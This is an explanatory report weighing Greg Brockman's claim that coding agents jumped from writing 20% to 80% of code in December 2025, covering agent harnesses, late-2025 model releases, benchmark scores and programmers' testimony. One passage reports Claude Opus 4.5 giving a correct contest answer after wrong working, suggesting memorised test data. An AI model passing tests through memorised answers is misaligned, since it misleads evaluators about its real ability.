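# Greg Brockman's claim that coding agents went from writing 20% to 80% of code in December 2025

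## The remark, the speakers and the terms needed to follow it

In April 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of the AI company OpenAI, told an audience of startup founders that agentic coding tools had gone from writing 20% of "your code" to writing 80% of it during December 2025. He was on stage with Alfred Lin, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, at the firm's AI Ascent event in San Francisco. An agentic coding tool, or coding agent, is a program in which a language model reads a body of code, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats this until the task is complete.

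A fourfold rise within a month would be a very fast change in how people do skilled work. JBizNews' *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* paired the remark with the 75% that Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, had just given for new code at Google. Such figures are shares of code, meaning the part of new code that AI writes, and they depend on what one counts and when. Many headlines, such as The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026), also turned Brockman's estimate into a statistic about his own company. In the sentence about December, Brockman was talking about programmers in general, and he gave no method.

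### Brockman, Lin and AI Ascent

Brockman taught himself to code from web tutorials after high school, dropped out of Harvard and then MIT, and joined the payments company Stripe in 2010, where he became chief technology officer. He left in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, he recalled that he had kept coding for almost a decade after taking the top technical job at Stripe. He said software engineers now supply direction, judgment and feedback, and no longer need to know where the semicolons go. He admitted finding the shift difficult because he loved the older kind of work.

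When he spoke at AI Ascent, Brockman was also standing in as head of OpenAI's products for Fidji Simo, who had gone on medical leave in early April, The Next Web reported. OpenAI made the arrangement official on 15 May, according to a Wired story quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). His product organisation included the chatbot ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the interface through which outside developers use OpenAI's models. In July, after Simo's departure, he also took charge of the ChatGPT product business, PYMNTS reported in *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026).

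So Brockman was talking about a kind of product he sells. In the transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), Lin asked how founders should build when each new model may overtake what they have made. Brockman advised them to "lean in" to the tools, offered the December figures as a reason, and went straight on to new features of Codex, one of which OpenAI had announced that day. Earlier he had described OpenAI's business as buying, renting and building computing power and reselling it at a margin. An agent that works on a task for half an hour uses far more computing power than a tool that completes a line, so a shift towards agents suits that business. Brockman also has a personal stake in OpenAI, worth nearly $30 billion according to his May 2026 testimony in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk (AP, *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*, 2026).

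Lin also had an interest in OpenAI's success, because his firm, Sequoia Capital, owns a stake in it. Venture capital firms like Sequoia buy stakes in young companies and profit if they grow. Lin joined Sequoia in 2010 and led its investments in Airbnb, DoorDash and Kalshi, according to Temkin, in *Sequoia Names Alfred Lin and Pat Grady as New Co-Stewards*. He and Pat Grady took over leadership of the firm in November 2025, as Garfinkle (2025) reported for Fortune in *Roelof Botha steps aside as Sequoia's steward*. Sequoia's website dates its partnership with OpenAI to 2021 and lists Lin as one of the four partners responsible for it. Clark (2025), in *Sequoia Capital shakes things up with leadership change*, counted OpenAI among Lin and Grady's most lucrative investments.

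Sequoia has also invested in Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the main competitor to Codex. By November 2026, Sequoia had put in about $3 billion for roughly 1% of the company, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic获老股东加码* (2026). Both investments would benefit if people generally believed that agents now write most code.

AI Ascent is Sequoia's yearly invitation-only event for AI founders and researchers. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) reports that the fourth took place on 20 April 2026 and had more than 150 guests, including Demis Hassabis, Andrej Karpathy and Boris Cherny of Anthropic. Sequoia's partners were enthusiastic. Grady called AI a revolution in computation, and his colleague Sonya Huang declared 2026 the year of agents. Lin opened his conversation with Brockman by joking that Sequoia might invoice OpenAI for rent. He was alluding to the venue's past as OpenAI's first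 office, which Sam Altman had mentioned at an earlier AI Ascent, in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the 'Core AI Subscription'*.

### How a change to a program reaches its users

A program starts as source code, which is text files written in a programming language. A product's files form its codebase, which can run to millions of lines and have hundreds of people working on it at once. Because so many people rely on the same files, a sensible team does not let anyone change the live product directly.

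Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and a customer complains about being charged for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros. Somewhere in the codebase, a line checks whether the total is greater than 50. Adding one character makes it check whether the total is greater than or equal to 50, which fixes the bug.

The programmer makes that edit in a separate copy of the codebase, where a mistake does no harm. Then she writes a test, a short piece of code that runs part of the program and compares the result with the right answer. This test places an order of exactly 50 euros and checks that the delivery charge is zero. Teams keep their tests and run them all after every change, because fixing one part of the program can easily break another.

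Once the tests pass, she opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to the codebase, submitted for review. It shows every line she added or removed, with a title and a short description of the problem. A colleague reads it, may ask for a clearer name or a second test, and approves it or sends it back. Merging the pull request means accepting it into the shared codebase. The team can then deploy the new version, which means putting it on the machines that serve customers, so that 50-euro orders ship free.

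Coding is a fairly small part of software development. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead for Codex, listed the other parts in a podcast episode, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*. Before coding, developers have to come up with what to build, agree on it, design it and plan it; afterwards they test, deploy, maintain and document it. He recalled a statistic that engineers spend maybe 35 percent of their time coding, but had no source to hand.

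### The same bug fix with autocomplete and with a coding agent

Both kinds of AI coding help use a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Code is text, so the same method works on it. Autocomplete, the older kind, suggests the next few words or lines while a person types. OpenAI's first product named Codex was an autocomplete model from 2021. It powered GitHub Copilot, which Embiricos called perhaps the first really good AI product for programmers.

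With autocomplete, the programmer at the online shop has to find the bug herself. She reads the complaint, searches the codebase for the delivery charge, opens the right file and works out that the comparison is wrong. She deletes it and starts typing a new one. After a few characters the tool suggests an ending, and she presses a key to accept it or keeps typing to dismiss it. The suggestion may be wrong, because the tool has not run the code and has probably not been given the customer's complaint. Next she writes a test, and once she has typed its name, autocomplete can often fill in most of the lines. Then she runs the tests, reads any error messages, writes the description and opens the pull request.

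With a coding agent she pastes in the complaint and asks for a fix. To follow what happens next, one has to separate the model from the harness. A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives it tools, files, permissions and memory, and feeds results back to it. (Models, tools and harnesses were also the three ingredients of agents that Huang listed at AI Ascent.)

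The harness sends the model the complaint and a list of available commands. The model replies with one of those commands, such as a search of the codebase for the word "delivery". The harness runs the search and returns the results, and the model replies with a command to open one of the files. After reading the file, the model writes a test for an order of exactly 50 euros. The test fails when the harness runs it, which reproduces the customer's problem. The model then writes the edit, the harness applies it, and the test passes.

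The harness then runs the rest of the tests, and one fails. The shop's confirmation e-mail calculates the delivery charge with its own copy of the old comparison, so the e-mail and the bill no longer match. The harness sends the error message back to the model, which corrects the second copy too. When every test passes, the model writes a title and a description, and the harness opens the pull request. The programmer may have been working on something else the whole time.

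OpenAI researcher Hanson Wang explained in the Sequoia Capital episode that Codex does this work in the cloud, in its own container, an isolated computing environment with its own command line. In the early version discussed there, a session could last up to 30 minutes. Embiricos described using autocomplete as pairing with an AI and using Codex as delegating to one. The name can be confusing because OpenAI reused it. The company released a command-line tool called Codex CLI in April 2025, then launched the cloud agent in May under the name Codex, which it had also given to a 2021 model. Some of OpenAI's models from 2025 and early 2026 carry the name too. Since 2025, people who say "Codex" usually mean the agent.

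Claude Code came slightly earlier, in February 2025. The DeepLearning.AI article *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper* describes it as an agentic framework that Anthropic wrapped around its model Claude, in other words a harness. It first ran on the programmer's own machine, whereas the Codex app ran in a browser and did its work on remote computers. The difference was mostly one of convenience, and Codex CLI also let programmers work from their own command line.

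People had to learn how to delegate work to Codex. When OpenAI gave an early version to outside testers without instructions, many of them did not find it very useful. Embiricos and his colleagues compared them with users inside OpenAI and found that the insiders started many tasks at once, sometimes running the same task several times, and kept whatever worked. He gave the example of an animation bug that had held up the team for hours, until one o'clock in the morning before the launch. An engineer described the bug to Codex and ran the request four times, and only the fourth attempt fixed it. This is a company's account of its own product, but it includes the failures, and it shows that a person may have to sort good attempts from bad ones.

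Code also has to do more than pass its tests to be merged. Wang said OpenAI's earlier reasoning models could beat almost everyone at the company in programming contests but were not that good at writing code a team would accept. The researchers gave codex-1, the model inside the first version of the agent, further training in the habits of professional engineers: describing a pull request well, matching the style of the existing code, testing properly and showing the results. Embiricos compared this extra training to a gifted graduate's first three years in a job.

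A team has to teach coding agents its own habits. Programmers write them down in AGENTS.md, a text file in the project with instructions for agents, such as which command runs the tests. They can also save instructions for a particular kind of task as a skill, which an agent can use each time it repeats that task.

The pull request still goes to a person. Huang asked in the podcast whether that was necessary, since one can run code to see whether it works. Wang thought it would remain necessary for the foreseeable future, partly because early users needed to learn what the agent did well and badly, and partly because whether a change is correct can depend on facts that nobody put in the request. In the online shop, for example, if the 50 euros are supposed to exclude tax and only the sales department knows it, the agent's change can pass every test in the codebase and the bill will still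 be wrong.

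## The coding models and tools released up to December 2025

Claude Code and Codex were both less than a year old in December 2025. In the spring they mostly handled short, clearly defined jobs. By November OpenAI was reporting that one of its models had worked on a single task for more than a day.

### From Claude Code to GPT-5-Codex

Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code on 24 February 2025, together with a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Willison, 2025). The company wrote in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that the tool had completed in one pass tasks that would normally take 45 minutes or more by hand. It also said it had optimised its reasoning models somewhat less for mathematics and programming contests and more for the tasks businesses use such models for.

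OpenAI launched Codex CLI on 16 April 2025 and the cloud agent on 16 May. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI as an Agent* (2025) takes both dates from notes that OpenAI added to its 2021 post about the old Codex model.

The cloud agent ran on codex-1, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI trained codex-1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the training used real coding tasks, and codex-1 could run tests repeatedly until they passed.

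Users of the first version could not correct the agent while it worked, and it had no internet access during a task until June. OpenAI advised people to give it well-defined jobs, and its own engineers mostly used it for repetitive ones, such as renaming things, reorganising code and writing tests. OpenAI also told users to check all of the agent's code themselves before using it. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of the podcast with Wang and Embiricos, the agent sometimes gave up on a complicated task and apologised that it did not have enough time.

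OpenAI released GPT-5, its new general model, in August. On 15 September it added GPT-5-Codex, a version optimised for agentic coding, and on 23 September it opened that model to developers who pay by usage (OpenAI, *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, 2025). eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5 Codex Update* reported that in OpenAI's tests the model had worked alone for more than seven hours on difficult tasks. It also adjusted its effort to the job, using 93.7% fewer tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) than GPT-5 on the smallest tenth of jobs and spending about twice as long reasoning on the largest tenth.

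### Contest problems and messy codebases

Brockman has admitted that OpenAI was behind on this kind of work for part of 2025. In the 2026 interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him what Anthropic had seen that put it ahead. Brockman replied that 12 to 18 months earlier, OpenAI always had the best scores in programming competitions but had invested less in making its models usable in practice. A model could solve contest problems but have "never seen someone's real world codebase", which is messier than anything in a contest.

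Contest problems are convenient for training because the problem statement contains everything a solver needs and a program can check the answer. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had become very good at training models on tasks it could measure, and that it had started with mathematics and programming problems for that reason. Work on a company's codebase can't be checked as neatly, and it can involve difficulties that contests never include, such as the forgotten second copy of a rule in the online shop's e-mail code.

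Brockman said OpenAI got "very serious" about the problem around the middle of 2025. A team listed the kinds of messy situations OpenAI's models had not been exposed to, then looked for training data and built practice environments that reproduced ordinary software engineering, including odd interruptions. According to Sequoia Capital, building realistic environments for codex-1 was as difficult as developing the model, partly because real codebases have no consistent way of testing or documenting things. OpenAI responded by running the agent in identical containers during training and in the finished product.

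The product record roughly matches Brockman's dates, but some of this work began before mid-2025. OpenAI had already trained codex-1 on real tasks by May, and Anthropic had announced its move away from contest problems in February. Brockman said that OpenAI had caught up by the time of the interview and that people who compared the products directly tended to prefer OpenAI's. He cited no figures for this and conceded that OpenAI still had to fix its work on front ends, the parts of programs that users see.

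### Five releases between 18 November and 18 December

Three companies released five important coding models within a month. In their announcements, the companies rely mainly on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python codebases, all of which human engineers have confirmed to be solvable. SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, is considerably harder and covers four programming languages. Terminal-Bench 2.0, from researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, has command-line tasks, such as compiling code or setting up a server.

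Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first, on 18 November. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) reports scores of 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 54.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On the same day, Google launched its own harness, Antigravity, in which agents can use the editor, the command line and a web browser.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reports that it scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 73.7% and 52.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex. The predecessor ran at a lower reasoning effort setting, so part of the gain may come from letting the new model think for longer.

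The main new feature of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long coding session eventually fills it with old commands, files and error messages. The model was trained to prune this history when the window is nearly full, keep the most important parts and continue working. In internal tests, OpenAI observed it working on tasks for more than 24 hours and fixing test failures as it went.

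According to the same announcement, about 95% of OpenAI's engineers were using Codex every week, and those engineers were shipping about 70% more pull requests than before they adopted it. Neither figure measures the share of code written by Codex, and both predate December 2025, the month Brockman singled out.

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, in a post that ForkLog reproduced. The model's system card, a report on its test results, gives scores of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 52.0% on SWE-bench Pro and 59.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model also beat every human candidate, within the two-hour limit, on the take-home exam Anthropic sets for applicants to its performance engineering team. The model had an advantage that applicants don't have, because it made several attempts and a selection method chose among them.

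Opus 4.5 was also cheaper. One early customer said earlier Opus models had been too expensive for most work, but the new price made this one a possible default. At medium effort, it matched the best SWE-bench Verified score of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 while using 76% fewer output tokens. Anthropic also removed the Opus-specific usage caps for subscribers with access to the model, and updated Claude Code to ask questions and write an editable plan before starting work. These changes could have increased the share of code written by agents even where the model was no more capable than its predecessor.

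GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December, when OpenAI began rolling it out (*Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025). *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, wrongly places the release in November. The error may come from confusing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1, since Willison attributes the improvement he noticed in November to Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex.

Soon after Gemini 3 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" on 1 December and told employees to improve the models and put off plans for advertising in ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* from DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 76.3% for GPT-5.1, and 55.6% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 50.8%.

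The last of the five, GPT-5.2-Codex, was released on 18 December. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) described it as a version of GPT-5.2 with better compaction and stronger performance on large changes to a codebase. Paying ChatGPT users could use it in Codex immediately, but developers using the API had to wait some weeks. It scored 56.4% on SWE-bench Pro and 64% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, according to OpenAI figures reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025).

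| Release date (2025) | Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | – | 54.2% |
| 19 November | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% | – | 58.1% |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 52.0% | 59.3% |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 55.6% | – |
| 18 December | GPT-5.2-Codex | – | 56.4% | 64% |

The models of 2026 have since overtaken all of these.

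In its 18 December post, OpenAI also described an example of how much direction an agent still needed. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at the company Privy, wanted to study a serious flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. He showed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the code that had fixed the flaw and asked it to identify the problem, but this failed, even when he used more prompts. He then guided the agent through the steps a professional would take, which were to set up a test copy, work out where an attacker might get in, and send large amounts of malformed input to those places. Within a week, this uncovered previously unknown flaws, and the React team published three on 11 December.

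### How far the scores can be trusted

Small differences in the table mean little, because the companies did not test under the same conditions. OpenAI ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on Terminal-Bench with the Codex CLI harness, while Anthropic used a different harness for Opus 4.5 and could not reproduce OpenAI's score. Anthropic also found that some tasks failed because the machine ran out of memory. After Anthropic fixed this, Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.7%, up from the 54.2% that Google had reported. That 2.5-point gain, with no change to the model, is twice the gap between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI labelled its scores as results on the public part of the test, while Anthropic described a set of 1,865 problems, so the two companies may not have used the same tasks.

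A model's training data may also have contained the answers. Anthropic tried to remove such material but admitted that some remained. On one mathematics contest question, Opus 4.5's working led to the wrong fraction, but it then gave the correct final answer, which suggests that it had memorised the answer. SWE-bench Pro was designed to be more resistant to this problem.

Even taken at face value, the scores rose by far less than the 60 points between 20% and 80%. GPT-5.2 scored 3.7 percentage points higher than GPT-5.1 on SWE-bench Verified, failing about a sixth fewer tasks. Anthropic's successive models Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 scored 74.5%, 77.2% and 80.9% on the same test. On Terminal-Bench they scored 46.5%, 50.0% and 59.3%, so the last and largest gain was about nine points.

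Brockman's estimate could still be right, because the benchmarks measure whether a model can solve particular problems, while he was estimating how much of programmers' work agents do. That share also depends on price, the harness and whether people trust the tool enough to use it. But anyone defending his estimate has to explain how a modest rise in ability could produce such a large change in use.

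### Brockman's explanation and his website test

When Kantrowitz asked what had happened in December 2025, Brockman said that new models had gone from being able to do about 20% of "your tasks" to about 80%, and that people therefore had to rebuild their workflows around AI. At AI Ascent he applied the same two numbers to code. The share of tasks an agent does can differ from the share of code it writes. If a programmer gives an agent most of her small fixes but writes one large new feature by hand, the agent has done most of the tasks but perhaps written little of the code.

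Asked how the models had made the leap, Brockman gave much of the credit to better base models. Pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, produces the base model. Reinforcement learning comes next, followed by final training for behaviour and usability. Brockman argued that each stage multiplies the value of the others. A more capable base model makes fewer mistakes during reinforcement learning and learns faster from the rest, so it improves more with the same amount of training.

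He also insisted that no single thing was responsible, because OpenAI was working on every part of the process at once. Elsewhere in the interview he stressed the harness, especially how a model gets its context and what actions it can take. He described the progress as continuous, summarizing it as "Slowly, slowly, slowly — all at once." He said the models had started from 20%, not zero, and had kept improving with every release since.

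Brockman's account is plausible, and he had spent most of the previous 18 months working on the computing infrastructure behind OpenAI's large training runs. Outsiders cannot check much of it, however. He did not say which release contained the better base model, and OpenAI did not discuss pre-training in its announcements of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. His explanation also covers only OpenAI's models, although Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was one of the strongest new models.

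Brockman cited his own test as evidence. When he was learning to code, he spent months building a website, and for years he has asked AI models to build it. During 2025 this took about four hours and several prompts. In December the model built the site from one prompt and "did a great job".

The test's one real strength is that Brockman kept the task the same while the models changed. But it is a single task judged by one person, the president of the company that makes the models. Building a new website also avoids the difficulty he had described earlier in the interview, which was understanding an old, messy codebase. His second example comes closer to that difficulty. An engineer he works with had been unable to get the models to do his low-level systems work. Now the engineer provides a design document, and the model writes the code, adds the measurements needed to monitor it, and finds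 and improves slow spots until the result is what he wanted.

### How steady progress can feel sudden

Some arithmetic helps explain why a small improvement could feel like a leap. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, such as finding the right file, understanding a function or making an edit, and one wrong step ruins the task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*³⁰.

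An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 30-step task with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 99.25% per step, the probability is 0.9925³⁰, or about 80%. An increase of 4.25 percentage points in per-step accuracy therefore nearly quadruples the share of tasks the agent completes.

The two rates per step are illustrative. Nobody measured them, but they give results close to Brockman's figures. One early customer told Anthropic that tool-calling and build errors fell by 50% to 75% with Opus 4.5. If the failure rate in the example fell by that much, from 5% to between 2.5% and 1.25%, the agent would complete between 47% and 69% of the tasks. A single new model could therefore produce a large part of the jump if real tasks behaved like this.

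The effect depends on the length of the task. With the same improvement per step, success on a task of five steps rises only from 77% to 96%, and a user who asks for small things may barely notice. On a task of 200 steps, it rises from practically zero to 22%, so someone with very large projects would still call the agent unreliable. Two programmers using the same new model in the same week could therefore disagree about whether anything had changed.

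The calculation's main omission is that agents can notice and repair their errors, as in the bug-fix example. They can't repair errors they miss, but suppose an agent still gets 5% of its steps wrong and catches and repairs 85% of those errors. Only 0.75% of its steps then end in an uncorrected mistake, and it again completes about 80% of the tasks. This fits what OpenAI was training for, from codex-1 rerunning its tests to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fixing its own test failures.

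The steps in a real task also aren't independent. An agent that misreads the complaint at the start will probably get most of the later steps wrong, and one that has understood the codebase will find the remaining steps easier. Some mistakes don't ruin the task, because a programmer can often fix a nearly correct pull request in a few minutes.

The other half of the explanation is how people respond to more reliable agents. An agent that fails four times out of five is hardly worth using on a long task, because its user has to read each attempt, reject most and often do the work herself. Once it succeeds four times out of five, it makes sense to try the agent first. The amount of work people give the models can therefore jump even if the models improve smoothly. *November Inflection* quotes Willison, who described models improving incrementally until they cross "an invisible capability line".

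People also need time to find out that a tool has improved. Brockman told Kantrowitz that users' idea of what AI can do changes rather slowly. The Christmas break may have sped this up because, as *November Inflection* points out, it gave people who had been too busy with their jobs a couple of weeks to try the new models.

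## The first accounts of the change, January to March 2026

Programmers began describing the change publicly over the holidays and in January. People were already using the figures 20% and 80% about three months before Brockman cited them at AI Ascent.

### Karpathy's 20% and 80%

On 26 January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI and Tesla, posted on X that in November he had done about 80% of his coding by hand and with autocomplete, and 20% with agents. In December he did 80% with agents, and the other 20% was "edits+touchups". He considered this the biggest change to how he worked in roughly two decades of programming, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*.

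These are Karpathy's rough figures for his own work, and he didn't specify whether he was counting lines, tasks or hours. The 80% for November includes autocomplete, so AI was probably already writing more than a fifth of his code by then. He suspected that something similar was happening to a double-digit percentage of engineers, which could be as few as one in ten, but he didn't claim that it was happening to most programmers.

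The Decoder presented the post as a reversal, because Karpathy had said of agents in October 2025 that "they just don't work". The reversal looks smaller in the full interview, which Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy was talking about agents that could replace an employee or an intern, and he complained that they couldn't remember what people told them or operate a computer properly. A minute earlier he had called existing agents, including Claude and Codex, extremely impressive and said he used them daily. He was objecting to the slogan that 2025 was the year of agents, which thezvi attributes to Brockman, among others, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*.

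Karpathy complained that coding agents had been "net unhelpful" on nanochat, his small codebase for training a chatbot. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes him explaining that agents were very good at boilerplate, the routine code that appears all over the internet, but kept misunderstanding nanochat because it didn't do things in the usual way. Someone with that experience might well have agents write about a fifth of his code.

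In January he still found many faults in the models. They made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. They didn't ask for clarification, point out inconsistencies or push back when they should have. They overcomplicated things, left dead code behind, and might write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then shorten them as soon as he objected. He advised anyone with code that mattered to "watch them like a hawk". He benefited mainly from being able to take on projects he would otherwise have skipped, and less from working faster. Extra projects like these can raise an agent's share of code even if the programmer writes as much by hand as before.

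Karpathy put the change more strongly in late February, when he wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports his example of a dashboard for analysing video. He described it in plain English and an agent built it in 30 minutes, solving problems along the way. Three months earlier, he said, it would have taken him a weekend. He added that agents still needed human direction, judgment and oversight. The February wording is hard to reconcile with his figure for November, since he would hardly have given 20% of his coding to tools that didn't work. The January version is probably more accurate.

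Karpathy repeated the numbers in an interview, saying he had gone from "80-20" to "20-80" in December. The AI Corner's *Andrej Karpathy* quotes the remark but gives the wrong year. He also described the change at AI Ascent, according to Analytics Drift. There is no evidence that Brockman took the figures from Karpathy, though he could have. Eighty-twenty is a common ratio, and both men could easily have chosen it independently to mean "most" and "a little".

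### The engineers in Brockman's post, and Boris Cherny

Brockman published his own account in early February, around the time OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The post was mainly a set of working rules for OpenAI's engineers. Some of them had told him that they previously used Codex for unit tests (small tests of individual parts of a program) and that it now wrote essentially all their code. He acknowledged that not everyone had made that change.

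The post's description of work before the change fits what OpenAI wrote in May 2025, when its engineers mostly gave the agent repetitive jobs such as tests. The description of work after the change is second-hand, from an unknown number of people whom Brockman chose to quote. It also concerns OpenAI's staff, whereas his April statement was about programmers in general. If anything, the post suggests that the change was uneven even at OpenAI, which makes Codex.

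Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote on 27 December that he had merged 259 pull requests in the previous thirty days, adding 40,000 lines and removing 38,000. He said Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written every line (Willison reproduces the post). That is between eight and nine pull requests a day. His changes made the codebase only about 2,000 lines longer, so much of the work must have replaced or moved existing code. Counting the lines added would make the work look far larger than counting the net change.

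When Karpathy posted his figures in January, Cherny replied that AI had written 100% of his own code for more than two months and that he no longer made even small edits by hand. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes an OpenAI researcher, known on X as Roon, who had stopped writing code.

Cherny has given different starting dates. "More than two months" before late January means November at the latest, and he also named November in an interview with Lenny Rachitsky (transcript at Versolexis). In June he said it had been "I think, eight months", Fortune (2026) reported, which would put the start in October, before Anthropic released Opus 4.5. As an employee he may have had early access to the model, but a slip of memory seems just as likely. If he can be a month off even though he counts his pull requests, other people's memories are weak evidence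 for the exact month.

Cherny's figure for the whole company was also too high. He wrote that AI produced "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, while a spokesperson told Nolan that it was between 70% and 90%, and about 90% for Claude Code itself. Someone who works entirely through agents, and whose colleagues mostly do the same, can easily overestimate how much other people use them. Brockman could have made the same mistake when he estimated a share for programmers in general.

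### November or December?

In his first note on the change, on 4 January, Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 "in November" as an inflection point. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* (2026), he recalls that code from the earlier models mostly worked but needed very close attention, whereas the new models did what he asked almost all of the time. By April he was typing about 5% of his code himself.

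Martin Fowler also dates the change to November, in *November Inflection*, but he probably took the month from Willison's January note, since he quotes it and repeats its wrong date for GPT-5.2. Fowler also quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand "sometime in late 2025", after almost four decades, without realising they would be the last.

Others dated the change to a particular month. The writer Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, wrote in the New York Times that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. Gustav Söderström, co-chief executive of Spotify, told investors in February that his company's best developers hadn't written a line of code since December, according to *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026).

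November is the better date for the improvement in the models, and December for the change in how people worked. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, so a programmer who switched to agents that day would still have done most of November's coding the old way. December would have been the first full month of working with agents, and a comparison of the two months would look much like Karpathy's. Willison, in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), says it took "a little while" for the improvement to become clear. Brockman had another reason to think of December, since OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex that month.

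Willison reproduced an activity graph from the code-hosting site GitHub, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory. It shows scattered contributions by Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop company Shopify, from June to November, then far more from December to February. The graph covers one person and doesn't show who or what wrote the code, but the increase is consistent with a change in December.

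### The growth in Codex use

On 2 February, OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) reported that overall usage of Codex had doubled since GPT-5.2-Codex came out in mid-December, and that more than a million developers had used it in the past month. OpenAI did not define "usage", which could mean people, requests or tokens.

A doubling in under seven weeks is a big increase, but a move from 20% to 80% would require a much bigger one. Suppose agents write 20 of every 100 lines and people write the other 80. If the agents' output doubles and the extra lines replace human ones, the agents' share rises to 40%. If people keep writing their 80 lines, the total grows to 120 and the agents' share rises to only 33%. To reach 80%, the agents would have to write four times as much in the first case and sixteen times as much in the second.

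The figure suggests that the typical Codex user's work changed less than Karpathy's had, but it doesn't refute Brockman. It misses the first half of December and covers only one product, leaving out Claude Code, which many of the people quoted here were using. A total for all users can also hide a minority who changed their habits completely.

Codex use kept growing well after December. By 27 February, OpenAI had told Fast Company, for *Inside OpenAI’s fast-growing Codex* (2026), that weekly users had tripled since the start of the year and token usage had risen fivefold. Tokens per user had therefore risen by about two thirds. Better models were part of the reason, but OpenAI had also opened Codex to free users for a limited time and doubled paying users' usage limits when it launched the Codex app on 2 February. Codex use may well have grown faster in February than in December.

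### Early adopters, sellers and new projects

The main strength of this testimony is that some of it comes from people with nothing to sell. Willison collected several accounts from sceptics. Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic, found Opus 4.5 and its successors "an order of magnitude better" than models only months older, and complained that he couldn't say so without sounding like a promoter. Chris Ashworth, whose company makes theatre lighting and sound software, had checked on the tools occasionally for two years and thought they were garbage. He tried again in January and built a lighting application in a few days, though he still thought it was awful to ship code that nobody had read.

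So many people described a change in the same few months that it is hard to believe nothing happened, but their accounts don't show how many programmers were affected. Willison was gathering posts about an inflection point he already believed in, and people whose work had stayed the same had little reason to write one. The accounts also influenced each other, since Cherny was answering Karpathy and Fowler was quoting Willison. Cherny, Roon and Brockman all work for companies that sell coding agents. Söderström doesn't, but he was speaking to investors, and only about his best developers.

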